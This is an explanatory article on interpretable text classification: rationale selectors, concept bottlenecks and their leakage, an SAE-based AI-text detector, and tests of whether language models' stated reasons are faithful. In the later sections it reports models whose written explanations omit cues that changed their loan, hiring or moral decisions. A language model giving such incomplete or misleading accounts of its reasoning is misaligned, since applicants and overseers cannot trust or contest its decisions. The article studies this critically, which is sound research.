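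Many developers accept black boxes because they expect a simpler model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this expectation a myth, at least for data in tables of meaningful properties. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, but three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests in one Florida county about as well. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

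Text doesn't come as a table of meaningful properties, so the obvious transparent classifier has a weight for every word or pair of words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) compared a model of this kind with neural networks at predicting the ratings in beer reviews. With 260,000 training reviews, the word-weight model had a mean squared error of 0.0154, compared with 0.0087 for the best network. With all 1.58 million reviews, its error fell to 0.0100, still higher than the network's error with a sixth of the data. By then it had 7.3 million weights, too many for anyone to read, though a person could still add up the weights behind a single prediction.

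On other tasks the gap nearly disappears. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, compares a fine-tuned language model with a linear classifier that uses about 930 countable properties of style, such as punctuation and function words. The style classifier had an F1 score of 99.6 at recognising peer reviews written by GPT-4o, and the language model scored 100. The task of recognising machine-written text of all kinds gave mixed results. The style classifier scored 77.9 and the language model 98.0 on texts from familiar sources, but on a test set from new sources they scored 72.0 and 75.2. How much performance a transparent classifier loses therefore depends on the task and on how far real texts differ from the training data. Measuring that loss means training both kinds of model, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

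### Passing only a rationale to the predictor

Lei and colleagues wanted to keep the accuracy of a neural network and still get reasons from it. Their design has two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale. A predictor then computes the rating from those words alone. The two networks train together to minimise

$$(\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

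where $\hat y$ is the predicted rating, $y$ is the true one, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The second term charges for every word kept. The third charges each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. In "The screen is bright but the battery died", keeping "battery died" costs $2\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, and keeping "screen" and "battery" costs $2\lambda_1+4\lambda_2$.

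The selector learns from the ratings, so nobody has to mark rationales in the training data. In a network trained to predict ratings for a beer's appearance, the selector kept only 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences about appearance. In a comparable network, 80.6% of the words with the highest attention weights came from such sentences. This test checks only whether the words are about the right subject, so a word can pass without justifying the rating.

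The design does guarantee that the predictor uses only the words it receives. *MIL-BERT* (2026) offers a related guarantee for very long texts. Its selector keeps the excerpts with the most extreme value on each feature, and by design those excerpts contribute most to the final score. A reader learns which excerpts mattered, but still has to work out what the network responded to in them.

### How a selector can give the label away

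The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has read everything, and its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves lack.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) illustrates this with a selector that keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify each text from the position of the selected word. Its accuracy is perfect and the rationale is as short as possible, but explains nothing. A selector that picks a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones would work equally well. Something similar happened in practice when one version of the design selected ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water.

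The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this network fails. A selector that keeps only a first or last word leaves all the evidence behind, so the third network succeeds and the selector isn't rewarded. In effect, the training now encourages comprehensiveness. On the same beer review, the improved selector kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

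Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that such codes can also arise by accident. They trained a selector to keep a random 10% of each beer review, and a predictor still learned to label the snippets with about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews labelled only about 58% of the same snippets correctly, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may largely have memorised its training snippets.

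Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained an attacker network to find words in each text that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop out of a complaint to get the wrong label. Attacks on the standard design succeeded very often. The researchers then trained the predictor to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker selected, which reduced the success rate to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

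The table compares the standard design with this improved one when the selector keeps about 10% of the words. Overlap is the F1 score, out of 100, between the selected words and those that people marked.

| Task | Accuracy, standard | Overlap, standard | Accuracy, improved | Overlap, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 79.7% | 48.8 | 82.8% | 57.8 |
| Hotel: location | 97.5% | 47.1 | 97.5% | 51.7 |
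| Hotel: service | 97.5% | 33.5 | 97.0% | 47.1 |

On hotel service, overlap rose by nearly 14 points while accuracy barely moved, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice a bad selector. Overlap is also limited because it measures only plausibility.

Stronger networks don't solve the problem. With BERT in both roles, the standard design's overlap for beer appearance was only 20.0, and the best version that Liu and colleagues tested reached 33.6. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also notes that this design produces poor rationales with pretrained models, plausibly because a more capable predictor learns a code more easily.

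Another approach is to avoid training the two networks together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) chooses words by their importance scores and trains the predictor separately. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) goes further and trains the selector to recognise sentences that are evidence for named variables. Because that selector doesn't learn from the outcome it helps to predict, its choice of sentences is unlikely to encode that outcome. However, its training labels come from three language models, so it learns their mistakes about what counts as evidence.

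### Computing the label from named concepts

A concept bottleneck uses a short list of named scores instead of selected words. One network scores the text on each concept, and a second part, often a single linear layer, computes the label from those scores alone. The email classifier that Bogani and colleagues tested has this structure, with six concepts such as time pressure. Training usually requires two sets of labels, one for the classes and one for the concepts.

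The scores can contain more than their names suggest. Suppose an email classifier gives "time pressure" a score of 0.93 for urgent emails that are fraudulent and 0.90 for urgent emails that are legitimate. A person reads both scores as "yes". But if the logit for "fraud" is

$$100 \times (c - 0.915),$$

where $c$ is the score, then 0.93 gives a fraud probability of 82% and 0.90 gives 18%. The first network has recognised the fraud by some other cue, perhaps the sender's address, and hidden the answer in the second decimal place.

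Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because the team helps to predict "male". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to miss. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that score similarly on both concepts and labels but leak by different amounts.

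One can measure leakage by comparing each predicted score $c_i$ with the true answer $c_i^*$. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score that equals

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(y \mid c_i^*) - H(y \mid c_i)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label $y$. The two terms above it are the uncertainty that remains after learning the true answer and after learning the score instead. If knowing whether an email really applies time pressure leaves 80% of the uncertainty about fraud, and knowing the classifier's score leaves 50%, the leakage is 0.3.

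A simpler test needs only a second training run. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so that they are unrelated to the inputs, and trains the classifier again. A classifier that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. One existing type of bottleneck did much better than guessing on photographs, because its output layer predicted the class from finely graded scores.

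Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.93 and 0.90, but the first network could still output "yes" for the wrong concept whenever that helps predict the label, as in the basketball example. Most of these experiments used images or artificial data, so it isn't clear how much concept bottlenecks leak when the input is text. A developer can find out with the shuffling test.

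### An AI-text detector made of named features

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts before training starts. Dugan and colleagues took their list from sparse autoencoders instead. They started with Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights, and fine-tuned it to recognise machine-written text. The training data were 610,000 documents from COLING, a collection of texts by people and by 41 language models. They then built a second, more transparent classifier in four steps:

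1. They adapted ready-made SAEs for layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 to this kind of text. Each SAE has 16,384 features.
2. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, named each feature and used the name to estimate how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents.
3. They kept the features whose estimated and actual responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.
4. They recorded each remaining feature's highest activation in each document and trained a logistic regression on these values. It penalises large weights, so most features end up with a weight of zero.

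The result is a sum with one term per named feature, so a user can list the features that counted most for "AI" or "human". To see which ingredients mattered, the researchers also built versions with features from the original Gemma, before it had learned to detect anything. These are the F1 scores:

| Classifier | Familiar sources (COLING dev) | New sources (COLING test) | Another collection (RAID) |
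|---|---|---|---|
| Neural detector (fine-tuned Gemma) | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Stylometry | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Named features of the detector, adapted SAEs | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features of original Gemma, ready-made SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Named features of original Gemma, adapted SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The classifier in the bottom row scored 17 points higher than the neural detector on new sources and 7 points lower on familiar ones. On the COLING test set, it scored 92.2 both with and without the filter for well-named features. With the ready-made SAEs, the filter lowered the score from 88.9 to 80.9.

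False alarms matter when a detector's output can lead to an accusation. When at most 5% of human texts could be wrongly flagged, the bottom-row classifier caught 89.2% of the machine-written texts in the COLING test set, while the neural detector caught 53.2%. The researchers suspect that Gemma had already learned features of AI-written text in pretraining, but they leave that question to later work.

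A good result for the bottom-row classifier isn't evidence of how the neural detector works. The classifier is a new model, built from a network that was never a detector, and it succeeds on texts where the neural detector fails. If a university had accused a student based on the neural detector's output, it couldn't use the classifier's list of features to justify that decision. It would have to run the classifier on the essay and rely on that result instead.

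The classifier built on the detector's own features is closer to an explanation, and its scores in the table are similar to the detector's. But two classifiers with the same F1 score can disagree about individual texts, and as Rudin points out, even classifiers that agree can use different information. The detector also did better when false alarms had to be rare. On RAID, with the same 5% limit on false alarms, it caught 74.9% of the machine-written texts, while the version with named features caught 64.5%. A more flexible classifier on the same features recovered most of such losses, so combinations of features seem to matter, and a simple sum leaves them out.

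### Whether the names are right

A reader can inspect the logistic regression, but a network with two billion weights still computes the activations, and a language model named the features. To test the names, Dugan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from each of two collections and had Gemini rewrite each document many times, removing only one named feature each time. If a name is right, the rewrite should change the prediction about as much as switching off the feature inside the classifier.

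The rank correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING and from 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, depending on the classifier. For the classifier that scored best on new sources, the correlation on COLING was 0.54, and the two effects had the same direction for 81% of features. The names are therefore informative, but a single name could easily be misleading.

Some of the mismatch comes from the test. Many common features in COLING respond to full stops or the beginnings of sentences, which are hard to avoid in a rewrite. In the rewrites for that classifier, the targeted feature changed by only 37% of its typical activation, and the other features changed by 14% on average.

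As with other SAEs, some feature names are too broad. In an informal check of some features, about half the names were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

The most useful result comes from the peer reviews, which every trained classifier had labelled almost perfectly. One strong cue for GPT-4o was a feature named "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", which occurred in 11 human reviews and 54,293 AI-written ones. Another feature, which counted towards "human", responded to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark. It occurred in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI-written ones.

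Whether these cues are shortcuts is debatable. If GPT-4o writes double colons everywhere, they are legitimate evidence, but they may come from the way somebody prompted it for this collection. Dugan and colleagues would leave the decision to whoever runs the detector, case by case. The named features make that decision possible, whereas an F1 score of 100 gives nobody a reason to check for shortcuts. On COLING, the ready-made SAEs also revealed some doubtful cues, such as HTML code and the standard wording of software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it.

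Openness has a cost here, because people who know which features a detector uses find it easier to evade.

A typical COLING document activates about 100 of the features that the best classifier uses, so even this explanation needs shortening to be readable. Shortening it leaves out features with small contributions, although their combined contribution may be large.

### Reasons in a language model's own words

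A language model can give a label and an easy-to-read reason for it without extra training. But it generates the reason the same way it generates any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no separate access to the process behind its prediction, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for cues that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. A language model read 30 examples from a task and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions. For each attribute, a program made two versions of many inputs, one with the attribute and one without it, and the tested model decided on both. The researchers reported an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30%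 of the answers where the decision changed.

One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model described the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where its decision changed.

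In the hiring task, the hidden influences shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, usually in favour of women and applicants with names common among Black Americans. These effects are small, and the researchers discarded many other attributes because the models did cite them. Some decisions may also have changed at random, leaving the models no influence to cite, since they answered each version only once. The results still show that a model can give a sensible reason and leave out something that affects who gets a loan.

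Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's stated reasons help predict its later answers. They described patients, employees and other cases in short texts and asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements with explanations. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer on a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If a model's explanation gives chest pain as the deciding factor in its diagnosis, its answer should stay the same if the patient's age changes.

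Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% gives a value of 0.2. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with values from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain some information that isn't available from outside the model.

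Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These two studies are compatible, because a stated reason can describe a model's main criteria well enough to improve predictions and still omit a cue that changes a few decisions in a hundred. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. Size alone may not bring much improvement, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

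Weaker tests can make written reasons look better than they are. *READER* (2026) describes an AI-text detector that writes a rationale for each verdict. A separate classifier recovered the verdict from the rationale with 99.8% accuracy, even without the words "AI" and "human". This shows that the rationale matches the verdict, but a rationale made up after the verdict would match it too. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares explanations with the evidence a simple linear classifier finds in the same text. This can show whether an explanation mentions relevant words, but not whether the language model used them.

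Changing the text tests the model's stated reason more directly. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a test that inserts a word and, if the label changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. A model could pass by mentioning every word, so a later version measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than others. One can also ask for a reason that is easy to check. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that requests the single word without which the sentiment would be impossible to determine, so one can delete that word and run the model again. The prompt should stay the same both times, because asking for an explanation can affect how well a model performs.

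A moderator can use a written reason as a hypothesis about why the model made a particular decision. An appeal requires the real reason, so a written reason isn't enough unless it has been tested. The test should include likely cues that the written reason leaves out.

### Language models trained with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with named concepts built in from the start. The model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion weights. Between the transformer and the output layer, it has a concept bottleneck with more than 33,000 concepts. The logit of every possible word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed remainder, which holds whatever the concepts don't cover.

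The company needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, far too many for people to supply. Its software extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the list of concepts, and trained an annotator to label the rest. The model was also trained to fill in words hidden at random, so scoring words by removing them doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale. On general benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger versions also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed part.

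This is the best evidence so far that a capable language model doesn't have to be opaque, though it comes from the model's developer, which also chose the measures of interpretability. The concepts may also be named incorrectly, even though the sum is exact. As in any concept bottleneck, a concept's score may contain information that its name doesn't cover, and an ordinary transformer still computes the scores. Someone who used such a model to label reviews could see which concepts raised "positive" over "negative". They would also need to check how much of the difference came from the unnamed part, because most of the decision would be unexplained if the named concepts accounted for only 30% of it.
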